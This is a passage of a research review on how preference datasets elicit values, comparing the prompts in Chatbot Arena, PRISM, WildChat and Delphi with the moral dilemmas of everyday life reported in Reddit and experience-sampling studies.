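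Another reply is to build the list of values from people's own problems. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) took 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. Repeated grouping reduced 2,288 values to 175, then 33, then four: achievement, benevolence, security and exploration. These four closely match the broad groups in Schwartz's theory, which could mean that researchers' lists are less arbitrary than critics fear. The match gives only limited support for this, because the researchers had already decided that there would be four groups, and GPT-4o had very probably been trained on text about Schwartz's theory.

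In Chen and colleagues' data, security against respect and security against connection were the two most common conflicts in the forums for men, women and friendship, while stability against growth was the most common in the careers forum. A full pairwise design would give rare conflicts as much space as common ones. This is acceptable because a study can first estimate the weight on each value, then check how often each conflict arises in real life. Chen and colleagues collected the dilemmas from people but the choices from three language models, so their results don't show how the people who posted would have ranked the values.

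### Whether the scenarios and options are realistic

Chen and colleagues also object that model-written scenarios may miss how conflicts arise in real life. Chiu, Jiang and Choi had tried to check this using 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They found the three most similar generated dilemmas for each post and judged about half of the 90 matches to be similar to the post. This suggests that many real conflicts have a counterpart among the generated dilemmas. But because they compared only the closest matches, the result can't show that a typical generated dilemma resembles anything people face.

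Another problem is that a researcher's label for an option may not match the value people see in it. For example, someone who thinks a helpful assistant just writes the resignation letter would pick the option labelled "autonomy", and the researcher would count that as a vote against helpfulness.

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested labels against the values people hold. They selected 104 real queries from shared ChatGPT conversations, chats on the Chatbot Arena site, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. They first asked GPT-4o to write responses that each expressed a chosen value, but only 11.25% matched the intended value. They then asked for five different responses to each query without naming any values.

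The researchers recruited 681 people, and about 46 of them rated each response on how similar it was to their own thoughts. They also filled in a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values. If people who scored high on security tended to identify with a response, and people who scored low did not, the response became a measure of security, so no one had to guess what it expressed. Han and colleagues then had 44 language models rate the responses, so the published value profiles describe models, although the measure was built from people's answers.

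The method is stricter than labelling by eye, but some of its links are probably accidental. *Value Portrait* tested 5,200 correlations between 520 responses and ten values, and kept those above 0.3 in either direction. With 46 raters, about 4% of unrelated pairs would pass that threshold by chance, which is roughly 220 pairs, compared with the 549 that passed. Repeating the test with a second sample of people could show which correlations recur. *Value Portrait* also has people rate one response at a time, so it doesn't make them choose one value over another.

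*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) combines real situations with designed trade-offs. The researchers took 3,000 advice-seeking posts from Reddit and had two language models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each question offered four of these actions. Two experts asked to find the action that expressed a given value were right 91.3% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The figure in *Value Portrait* was 11.25%, probably because the tests differed. Readers may agree that an action expresses security even if people who prize security don't especially favor it.

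### Letting a model choose the next question

Asking everyone about every pair wastes effort on questions whose answers are easy to predict. In adaptive elicitation, a model uses a person's earlier answers to choose what to ask next. The usual aim is to pick the question with the largest expected gain in information. For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the chance that a given kind of person says yes. The gain is

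$$H(\text{average } p) - \text{average } H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and the averages run over the kinds of people the respondent might be. Suppose she is equally likely to put honesty first or kindness first. If 90% of honesty-first people and 10% of kindness-first people would tell the friend that her novel is bad, the question yields about 0.53 bits. If 90% of both groups would tell her, it yields nothing.

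Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used a simpler version in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, telling GPT-4 to ask informative questions without calculating the gain. Their 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked some of them yes-or-no questions, asked others open questions, and gave others specific cases to judge. Another group wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences, with no questions to guide them. The researchers call these paragraphs user-written prompts, but unlike people who write prompts for preference datasets, these participants didn't go on to compare responses.

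GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. Its predictions were better with its own questions than with the paragraphs people had written in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed also counted toward the score. The yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three subjects. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing. On the moral subject, however, the advantage was not statistically significant, with only 20 to 30 people per method. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that adaptive questions are a good way to learn people's values.

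The email task shows why unguided descriptions can fail. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People may similarly leave out a value because no example has reminded them of it. But the researchers had already chosen the subject, so GPT-4 could ask someone about stealing bread without eliciting their views on honesty between friends.

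Later systems calculate the gain explicitly. *VISTA* (2026) picks the survey question expected to reveal most about a person's other answers, and stops when the best remaining question has only a small fraction of the first question's expected gain. *GUIDE* (Tiwari and Jabarian, 2026) applies a similar idea to conversation, but tests it on simulated investors. Neither system can look for a value it doesn't represent, because a question about that value would appear to offer no gain. Adaptive questions also don't cover values equally across people, because each person answers a different set.

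A model that asks people about their values might also change their answers. Li and colleagues found no shift in how people judged the test cases after talking with GPT-4, compared with people who had only written a paragraph. But *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports that talking with a language model temporarily moved its 50 participants towards more personal priorities.

### Choices in scenarios and conduct

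People who choose honesty in a scenario may still praise the novel in real life. The available evidence mostly compares one kind of answer with another, not answers with behavior. Huang and colleagues had 47 people complete a values questionnaire and then choose actions in about 110 scenarios. The average questionnaire scores for the ten values had a correlation of only 0.41 with how often people chose each value in the scenarios. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on ten values, and its 95% range is about −0.3 to 0.8.

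Language models show a similar gap. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked 16 values from models' choices in 3,000 generated dilemmas. They also asked two models which of two values mattered more to them, and for both models the stated ranking correlated negatively with the ranking from their choices. Privacy ranked 14th in their answers but first in their choices. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that all ten models they tested gave tradition and benevolence more relative weight in concrete conflicts than on a questionnaire.

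Designers can cite these gaps in favor of scenarios, since a concrete trade-off at least shows what someone would give up, which a questionnaire does not. But a ranking from scenarios may not carry over to other situations either. The Alignment Forum post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* reports that rankings built from the stress-testing data only sometimes predicted models' behavior in other tests.

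Votes on user-written prompts don't show how people act either, though they may come closer. A woman who asks how to talk to her friend about the novel may act on the response she picks, while a survey participant has no such conversation to prepare for. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving participants designed dilemmas about situations they will soon face with a friend, then asking both people what the participant actually said.

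## Do the prompts people write match ordinary use and ordinary life?

Defenders and critics of user-written prompts both want realistic datasets, but they define realism differently. Defenders want the prompts to match what people ask chatbots in normal use. Critics who reason like Brunswik want them to match the value conflicts people face in life. If a woman asks a chatbot only for recipes while she worries about her father's care, the first standard calls for prompts about recipes and the second for prompts about his care.

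### What Arena's visitors asked in 2025

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 judgments that Arena's visitors made between April and July 2025 on responses from 53 models. Visitors picked a winner 72.5% of the time and otherwise called a tie or said both responses were bad.

To group prompts by what people were asking, whatever words they used, the researchers had GPT-5 mini describe each prompt's topic in a short English phrase. They then sorted the phrases by meaning into 400 groups, much as Arena's founders had done with the prompts themselves. More groups would have been more specific, but each would have contained fewer votes, making it harder to tell the models apart. GPT-5.2 then proposed broader categories, which the researchers revised by hand, moving 13% of the groups. This left 53 mid-level categories under 8 broad headings.

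About 30% of the prompts concerned programming, software or AI development. Jung and colleagues conclude that Arena overrepresents software developers and AI practitioners, which fits its founders' guess that most early users were hobbyists and researchers. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and 205 asked how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry", a question people use to test language models. Together these make up only about 1% of the total, but they suggest that some visitors came to try out the models rather than to get help.

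Visitors picked a winner for 79% of the greetings, a higher share than in the full dataset, even though the responses often barely differed. The two shares aren't quite comparable, because few replies to a greeting are bad enough for a visitor to reject both. Jung and colleagues suspect the choices were arbitrary. Some visitors may have cared whether the reply was warm or brisk, but votes on greetings can't show how much they value honesty or loyalty.

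### How topic affects the rankings

A skewed mix of topics matters for a leaderboard only if models rank differently on different topics. To check, Jung and colleagues ranked the models within each mid-level category and compared each ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
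|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | Above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front-end programming | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

Even if Arena has far too few questions about home maintenance, adding more would hardly change the leaderboard, because models rank on those questions much as they do overall. In data processing, however, three of the eight Claude models ranked in the top five, though none made the overall top 20. A company that mainly needs its data processed could therefore pick the wrong model if it relied on the overall ranking.

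Noise lowers some of these correlations, since categories with few votes give less reliable rankings. The correlations also compare only how models rank, so they can't show whether visitors value the same things in each category. Visitors might choose the same models for relationship advice as for plumbing advice, but favor kindness in the first case and precision in the second.

Votes on technical prompts don't always measure technical quality either. Jung and colleagues found 2,143 maths problems that had a definite answer and for which two language models agreed on which responses were correct. Visitors chose the correct response 74% of the time when there was only one, but they still picked a winner 56% of the time when both were correct. The winning responses were often concise, but nearly as many elaborated beyond the minimum, so visitors didn't share a single taste. The maths votes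 therefore show something about how people like an answer presented, but little about which moral values they put first.

### Political and historical disputes on Arena

Jung and colleagues also looked for prompts on which people's values might lead them to prefer different answers. They had three language models vote on whether each of the 2,895 prompts in the history and geopolitics category raised a dispute on which reasonable people disagree. The vote identified 1,158 such prompts, about 0.85% of the whole dataset.

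The largest group, 444 prompts, asked for an evaluation of a political or historical matter. Another 249 were about contested subjects in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Only 88 asked directly for a value judgment, such as whether Israel or Palestine is right.

The true share of disputes is at least 0.85% if the models labelled the prompts correctly, and it is probably higher because the researchers searched only one of the 53 categories. Others cover philosophy and ethics, religion, and communication and relationships. A question about whether to tell a friend that her novel is bad would probably fall under relationships, which the researchers did not search. The figure therefore does not measure how many everyday dilemmas Arena contains.

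For most of the prompts that visitors wrote on contested subjects, they also couldn't choose between a response that took a side and one that stayed neutral. Of the 2,316 responses to these 1,158 prompts, 139 took a side, 22 refused to answer, and the rest presented several views. At least 1,019 of the prompts therefore had no one-sided response, so votes on them couldn't show whether visitors wanted a chatbot to take sides.

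That left 81 prompts on which visitors compared a one-sided response with a many-sided one and named a winner. The one-sided response won 54% of the time, with a 95% range of 44% to 65%. These results are compatible with anything from a mild preference for many-sided responses to a strong preference for one-sided ones. An 80% chance of detecting a true split of 54 to 46 would require about 1,200 such prompts. With 81, researchers can reliably detect only a split of about 65 to 35 or wider. The votes also don't record the visitors' own politics, so a visitor who chose a one-sided response may have liked its firmness or agreed with it.

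### ChatGPT and two open collections

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations with ChatGPT's consumer version. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%.

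Computer programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT use, about a seventh of Jung and colleagues' 30% for Arena. Some of that gap may come from classification, because the 30% also includes subjects such as cloud servers and choosing a language model, which Chatterji and colleagues might have put elsewhere. *How2Everything* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it applies ChatGPT's topic categories to two open collections. One is LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations that the team behind Chatbot Arena gathered from its public sites in 2023. The other is WildChat, whose creators gave people free chatbot access in return for permission to collect their conversations.

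| Topic | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Writing fiction | 1.4% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
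| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Questions about the model | 0.4% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

The overall gap can be expressed as the share of conversations that would have to change topic for one collection to match another. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of topic $i$ in the two collections, this is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Across the classification's 23 topics, the mix in ChatGPT use differs by about 32% from the mix in each of the two open collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Fiction, greetings, role play and questions about the model together make up 4% of ChatGPT use, but 21% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 17% of WildChat. How-to advice, health, shopping, cooking and relationships together make up 19% of ChatGPT use, but only 10% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.5% of WildChat.

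Some of this gap comes from when researchers collected the data and how they counted it. Chatterji and colleagues classified individual messages, while the figures for the open collections count conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M is also older than the ChatGPT sample, and its surplus of programming may partly reflect its age. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in the year to mid-2025. Age can't fully explain the surplus, because Arena's visitors were still asking many programming questions in 2025.

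Most of the conversations in both collections come without a vote, so they are not fully preference datasets. They are useful here because their users, like Arena's visitors, chose their own topics on free sites and let others publish what they wrote. PRISM and Community Alignment paid participants and invited them to write particular kinds of prompts, so those prompts could differ from ordinary use in other ways.

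### Whether ChatGPT is a fair standard of ordinary use

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds a similar pattern when comparing WildChat with Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot. Among the least active users of each, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively. Travel was more common in Copilot, at 3.2% compared with 0.6% in WildChat.

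WildChat's topics were closer to those of Copilot's most active users than to those of its least active users. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.19 between WildChat and the most active users and 0.28 between WildChat and the least active. Open collections may therefore attract heavy chatbot users. But creative writing made up only about 6% of the most active Copilot users' conversations, well below its share for any group of WildChat users.

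The share of work-related use also differs. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) classified most of 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia as work-related, whereas more than 70% of ChatGPT messages worldwide were not. However, they counted academic and technical requests as work, which may explain part of the difference. Australians may also use chatbots differently from people elsewhere.

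The way people use ChatGPT keeps changing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use it and that making, analysing or finding images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages by the second quarter of 2026. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information were still the most common uses. A preference dataset that matched ChatGPT use in 2025 would already contain too few requests involving images and other media.

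ChatGPT's public figures also leave out many programmers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and says this probably underrepresents technical use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is probably drawing technical work towards coding agents. If ordinary use means everything people ask of AI systems, programming must have a larger share than ChatGPT's figures suggest, and Arena's surplus of programming prompts is smaller than it looks. A researcher interested in everyday dilemmas has more reason to define ordinary use as what people ask a general chatbot, and the ChatGPT figures are the better guide to that.

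The categories used to classify conversations may hide personal ones. A study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), used both OpenAI's fixed categories and clusters formed from the conversations. The clusters showed uses that the fixed categories had merged into general ones. In Brazil, self-reflection and emotional conversations formed one of the five largest clusters, with 5.5% of personal conversations, but they weren't among the 15 largest in any of the other countries. The sample was uneven, so these shares can't represent whole countries, but they suggest that personal use of chatbots varies with where people live.

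### How often values arise in ordinary use

Topic shares can't show how often ordinary conversations involve values, because a request for help with an email might be about grammar or about leaving a job without hurting anyone. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for values directly in 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025. They produced the list of 3,307 values that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues later used in their stress tests.

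The researchers first used a language model to sort conversations by whether Claude's response relied mainly on facts or required significant interpretation. The second kind, which they call subjective, made up 44% of the sample, or 308,210 conversations. Claude then listed the values that the responses expressed and those that users stated outright.

The 44% figure greatly overestimates how often people bring chatbots a conflict of values. Writing an advertisement requires interpretation but need not involve any moral difficulty. Users stated no value in 54.9% of the subjective conversations. The values they stated most often were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, and authenticity came up most in marketing, fiction and career materials. These values concern the quality of a piece of work more than how to treat other people.

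Claude resisted the user's values in only 5.4% of subjective conversations, or about 2.4% of all conversations. Strong resistance mostly occurred when people wanted harmful or explicit material. The 5.4% figure would not include the person with the bad novel to review, since Claude could help her choose between honesty and kindness without resisting either.

The 5.4% and 44% figures can't be fairly compared with Arena's 0.85%. Jung and colleagues counted subjects on which people disagree, while *Values in the Wild* counted responses that needed interpretation and conversations in which Claude pushed back. A fair comparison would require a common definition of a value trade-off and the same labelling method.

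### Moral events in the course of a day

Researchers have used experience sampling to find out how often people encounter moral matters in life. In this method, which is close to Brunswik's random interruptions, a phone signals people at random moments and asks what has just happened to them. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled each of them five times a day between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. for three days. Participants reported whether they had committed, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour and, if so, described it in their own words.

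They sent back 13,240 reports, of which 28.9% mentioned a moral or immoral act. If those hours were typical, a person meets or hears about such an act in three or four of the twelve hours each day. Moral acts were slightly more common than immoral ones. The researchers sorted the descriptions by subject:

| Subject | Share of moral events |
|---|---|
| Care or harm | 50.6% |
| Fairness | 13.9% |
| Honesty | 12.8% |
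| Authority | 5.6% |
| Sanctity | 5.2% |
| Loyalty | 4.8% |
| Self-discipline | 3.8% |
| Liberty | 3.3% |

Honesty came up in about 3.7% of all reports, or roughly once every two days. Liberals mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty more often than conservatives did, while conservatives more often mentioned loyalty, authority and sanctity. A dataset could overrepresent some values simply because the people who wrote its prompts lean one way politically, even if each of them described an ordinary day accurately.

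Like Brunswik's student, participants did not choose the moments, but they decided what counted as moral and could ignore a signal. Half of them answered 80% of the signals or fewer, and people in the middle of an argument may be especially unlikely to pick up their phones.

A moral event also need not be a dilemma. Someone who gives up a seat on a bus has acted morally but may not have felt torn. Hofmann and colleagues' figures therefore show that moral matters arise often in daily life, but not how often people face a choice between two values.

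### Dilemmas that people post to Reddit

The Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" contains situations closer to the dilemmas in a preference dataset. People describe something they did or are thinking of doing, and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 posts. They developed a list of 29 types of dilemma, had people label 5,090 posts, and trained a model to label the rest. A post could contain several types:

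| Type of dilemma | What the person may have done | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | Something the other person in a relationship disapproves of | 44.2% |
| Behavioral overreaction | Reacted too strongly | 35.7% |
| Relational omission | Failed to do what the other person expected | 24.0% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% |
| Rudeness | Been impolite | 21.2% |
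| Revelation | Caused hurt by telling the truth | 14.3% |
| Private feeling | Had an emotion that may be wrong or excessive | 12.7% |
| Broken promise | Gone back on a commitment | 9.0% |
| Privacy violation | Invaded someone's privacy | 2.3% |

Dilemmas about revelation, which would include telling a friend that her novel is bad, are fairly common on the forum. About 80% of posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as with a mother, boyfriend or manager. The people involved can matter as much as the principle at stake. For example, dilemmas about failing to do what someone expected were more common with mothers than with boyfriends. A designed prompt about "a person" who breaks a promise would leave out the relationship.

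A single topic label would also lose some of what makes these dilemmas difficult. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, an earlier study of the same forum, found that most dilemmas combine at least two topics, such as family and money. Under ChatGPT's categories, a dispute about lending money to a brother would get only one label.

Reddit's users decide what to post, so the forum has the same problem as a collection of user-written prompts. Nearly half of these users are aged 18 to 29. Weddings alone account for 4.2% of the situations, which seems high for an event most people attend at most a few times a year. The forum's question also discourages posts about acts that are obviously wrong. On average, only 31% of the verdicts on a post went against its author. People may mostly post when they expect strangers to take their side, or most everyday conduct may be defensible.

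Yudkin and colleagues checked the results by asking 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe an experience that made them worry whether they were in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types of dilemma in this sample correlated at 0.73 with those on Reddit, and dilemmas about relationships were common in both. The forum is therefore a reasonable guide to which types are common or rare.

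It is less reliable for exact shares. A correlation of 0.73 means one set of frequencies accounts for only about half the variation in the other, although chance in a sample of 510 would lower the correlation somewhat. Privacy violations appeared in 2.3% of Reddit posts but in more than 10% of the Americans' accounts. Differences in labelling could explain part of that gap. The 510 participants also chose which experience to describe, so they probably favored incidents they remembered well and might not have recalled minor ones, such as praising a friend's cooking to be polite.

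### Which way the prompts are skewed

Open collections contain more programming, fiction, role play and small talk than ordinary chatbot use, and fewer requests for facts, health information and practical advice. The evidence is good because *How2Everything* uses ChatGPT's own categories and the comparison with Copilot shows the same pattern. It is weaker for Arena's 2025 prompts because Jung and colleagues sorted them into their own categories. ChatGPT's categories have no heading for political disputes, so they provide no baseline for judging whether Arena's 0.85% for such disputes is high or low.

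The comparison with life suggests that prompts about conflicts between people are scarce, but it can't show how scarce. Someone who sends ChatGPT 100 messages a week, 1.9% of them about relationships or personal reflection, would send about two such messages. At Hofmann and colleagues' rate, she would encounter or hear about moral acts in some 24 different hours that week. She would not want advice about most of those acts. She might also raise some of them in messages counted under other topics, for example by asking for help with an apology or asking how to persuade her father to see a doctor.

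Researchers could replace this guess with a measurement by repeating Hofmann and colleagues' study and adding two questions. They would ask participants after each signal whether they had felt torn between two courses of action, and later whether they had consulted a chatbot about it. The answers would show how likely each type of dilemma is to become a prompt, the number missing from the model of how life becomes a dataset. If they also labelled Arena's prompts with Yudkin and colleagues' 29 types, they could see which of the dilemmas people take to chatbots also reach a preference dataset.

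Making prompts match ordinary chatbot use would do little to make them match ordinary life. Relationships and personal reflection make up 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.9% of ChatGPT use, so giving LMSYS-Chat-1M the same mix of topics as ChatGPT would add only about four conversations on that subject per thousand. A developer who wants a chatbot to serve its current users might accept that, but a researcher who wants to know how people weigh honesty against kindness would still have very few relevant prompts, because people rarely bring moral problems to chatbots or rarely label them as moral problems when they do.

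## Do authors favour novel, provocative and humorous topics?

Open collections contain few prompts about conflicts between people, but that doesn't show that their authors wanted something more exciting. The hypothesis is that people who choose freely favour novel, provocative and humorous topics, and each of these preferences needs its own test. A question about abortion is provocative but neither new nor funny, while a limerick about a dishwasher may be funny without provoking anyone. There is direct evidence only for provocation, and much of it suggests that people write about controversial subjects when invited to. The evidence on humour is indirect, as is the little evidence on novelty, which suggests that people repeat familiar subjects.

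### The same people under three invitations

PRISM offers the best test of whether authors favour provocative topics, because its participants wrote prompts under three different invitations. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, Kirk and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. They asked each person for six conversations, two under each invitation. Participants picked an invitation before typing their opening prompt, so they could choose the order of the invitations but not how many conversations to have under each.

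| Invitation | What it asked for | Topics that went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "Ask, request or talk to the model about anything. It is up to you!" | Popular culture; recipes and cooking; travel recommendations |
| Values | Something important to the participant or representing their values, perhaps related to work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture | Managing relationships; job search; religion and spirituality |
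| Controversy | Something controversial, or on which people in the participant's community, culture or country would disagree | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity; the Israel–Palestine conflict; abortion |

To find the topics, the researchers grouped the opening prompts by meaning, much as Arena's founders had done. This sorted 70% of the prompts into 22 topics and left the other 30% ungrouped. For each topic they then fitted an equation of the form

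$$y = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{identity} + \gamma \cdot \text{invitation} + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is 1 if a conversation is on the topic and 0 if it isn't. The $\beta$ coefficients show how much likelier one group is than another to choose the topic, and the $\gamma$ coefficients do the same for the invitations. The remaining terms are a constant, $\alpha$, and an error, $\varepsilon$.

Climate change was the only topic without a significant link to the invitation. Identity (gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion) had a less consistent influence. With the invitation held constant, 11% of the coefficients were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and people born in the United States asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

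Kirk and colleagues found that in 84% of small neighborhoods of very similar prompts, the authors were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample of participants. One neighborhood, on whether God exists, contained prompts from seven religious and seven non-religious people. The invitation therefore predicted topic more consistently than the author's background did, although effects are harder to detect in small demographic groups.

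When PRISM's participants could choose any topic, they turned to recipes, travel and popular culture. They raised controversial topics largely when the researchers invited them to, which counts against a general taste for provocation. The wording of the invitations also seems to have influenced which specific topics they chose. The invitation to discuss values gave work, religion and relationships as examples, and the three topics associated with it were job search, religion and relationships.

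The open conversations may still understate how much controversy people would choose. Each participant had two other conversations set aside for controversial subjects, so someone eager to argue about abortion did not need to use an open one. Participants were also paid £9 an hour to complete a set number of conversations, and some may have asked for a recipe simply because it came to mind first. Finally, the results are associations. They show that recipes were more common under the open invitation, but not what share of the open conversations were about recipes.

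Current events probably influenced which controversies people raised. The war in Gaza had begun about six weeks before data collection started, so a study in another year might have found fewer prompts about Israel and Palestine.

The hypothesis also holds that people write too few mundane dilemmas. A request for a recipe is mundane, but it isn't a dilemma. In PRISM, managing relationships, the topic most likely to include the dilemma about a friend's bad novel, was associated with inviting people to discuss values. This suggests that people given a free choice write plenty of mundane prompts, but that a researcher who wants everyday dilemmas has to ask for something close to them.

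### How rankings moved with the invitation

The invitation also affected which models did well. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using 6,669 conversations, with equal numbers under each invitation. Their method resembles a random walk that moves from each model to its rivals according to how often they beat it. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends at that model, which is higher for models that win often.

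Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in the controversy conversations but not in the open ones. Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A leaderboard that used only one type of conversation would have ranked both models differently, even with the same pool of voters.

A likely reason is that models differed in how willing they were to discuss disputed subjects. Across all the conversations, refusing to engage lowered a response's score, and saying that an AI has no personal opinions lowered it less. But these features, together with formatting and length, explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

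Some of the movement in the rankings could be chance, since the top ten models had fairly similar scores when the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants. Rankings also varied with where people lived. Mistral-7b gained seven places among participants in Africa, while PaLM 2 lost four among those in the United States.

Kirk and colleagues then applied their method to votes from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and open models such as Zephyr-7b did significantly better. PRISM had more controversial and cultural prompts and fewer programming tasks, but it also had different participants with different incentives. The comparison within PRISM is better evidence that the topic makes a difference, because the same people wrote prompts in response to every invitation.

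### Provocation on a public site

People submitted much more provocative material to the public website for Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that predicts Americans' moral judgments. A visitor types a situation, such as "helping a friend", and Delphi returns a verdict, such as "it's good". Visitors don't compare responses, so the submissions aren't a preference dataset, but they do show what people write when they choose the subject. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the site received more than four million queries.

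The researchers had trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments, mostly about everyday situations. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) later discussed visitors' queries on subjects that were underrepresented in this training data. Some concerned social justice, and others weighed costs against benefits, as in "mass genocide for greater good". The contrast fits the hypothesis, since the striking cases came from people who freely chose their own topics, while the everyday ones came from a collection that researchers had assembled.

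However, Jiang and colleagues had picked out queries that Delphi got wrong, so these were not typical submissions. The training collection also had fewer extreme cases partly because one of its sources had deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing. For an improved version of Delphi, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries, of which about 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other social identities. Together these make up about three-quarters of the selection, but they are weak evidence of visitors' interests because the researchers had looked specifically for queries about identity.

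A second dataset, ValuePrism, gives a better view of what visitors submitted. To build it for *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) started with 1.3 million situations that people had typed into Delphi and kept about 31,000, or 2.4%. They removed questions, badly formed entries, and anything that wasn't an action or was unrelated to morality. GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties at stake in each remaining situation.

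The researchers also found an "outsize proportion" of toxic or sexually explicit material, which they labelled with a language model and limited to 5% of the dataset. This is the most direct evidence that people who choose freely can supply a lot of provocative material, but it is imprecise. "Outsize" is the researchers' judgment and comes without a number, and the 5% doesn't reveal the original share because they chose it as a target.

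Although a third of PRISM's conversations were meant to be controversial, Kirk and colleagues report a toxicity rate of only 0.06%, lower than in earlier datasets. People can argue about abortion without writing anything obscene, so "provocative" covers at least two kinds of prompt. PRISM's participants wrote about disputed subjects when asked, while some of Delphi's visitors submitted offensive material without being asked.

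After filtering, the largest groups of similar situations in ValuePrism were these:

| Situation | Number |
|---|---|
| Stealing bread to relieve hunger | 732 |
| Giving to charity | 81 |
| Killing or saving mosquitoes | 77 |
| Killing a bear | 68 |
| The trolley problem | 68 |
| Saving someone's life | 66 |
| Dealing with cats | 65 |
| Ignoring a phone call | 64 |
| Lying to friends to protect their feelings or the friendship | 62 |
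| Punching someone or other physical violence | 62 |

Lying to friends, the dilemma posed by the bad novel, was almost as common as the trolley problem, a famous thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save five. Visitors to a site about morality evidently do write about everyday dilemmas. But the ten groups make up only about 4% of the situations, and the researchers had already filtered the data heavily, so the table can't show how common either kind of dilemma was among the original submissions.

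### Who finds a dilemma funny

The best evidence on humour also comes from the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, someone on a footbridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger in front of it. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) asked 84 undergraduates to read one of the versions and say whether it was funny, whether it was amusing and whether it had made them laugh.

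Of the students who read the footbridge version, 63% found it at least a little humorous, compared with 33% of those who read the switch version. If half the students read each version, the 95% range for that 30-point gap is about 10 to 50 points. Readers also thought pushing the stranger was more wrong than flipping the switch, so one dilemma can be both funnier and more troubling than another.

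Students in the experiment laughed at dilemmas they hadn't chosen to write, so it doesn't show that authors favour humorous topics. Philosophers wrote the dilemmas, and Bauman and colleagues think they made them entertaining on purpose, to lighten a heavy topic. Psychologists then adopted them enthusiastically. Bauman and colleagues counted at least 136 papers on trolley problems between 2000 and 2012, including 65 that reported new studies using them. If amusing dilemmas are overrepresented, researchers are partly responsible, and giving them control of the prompts wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

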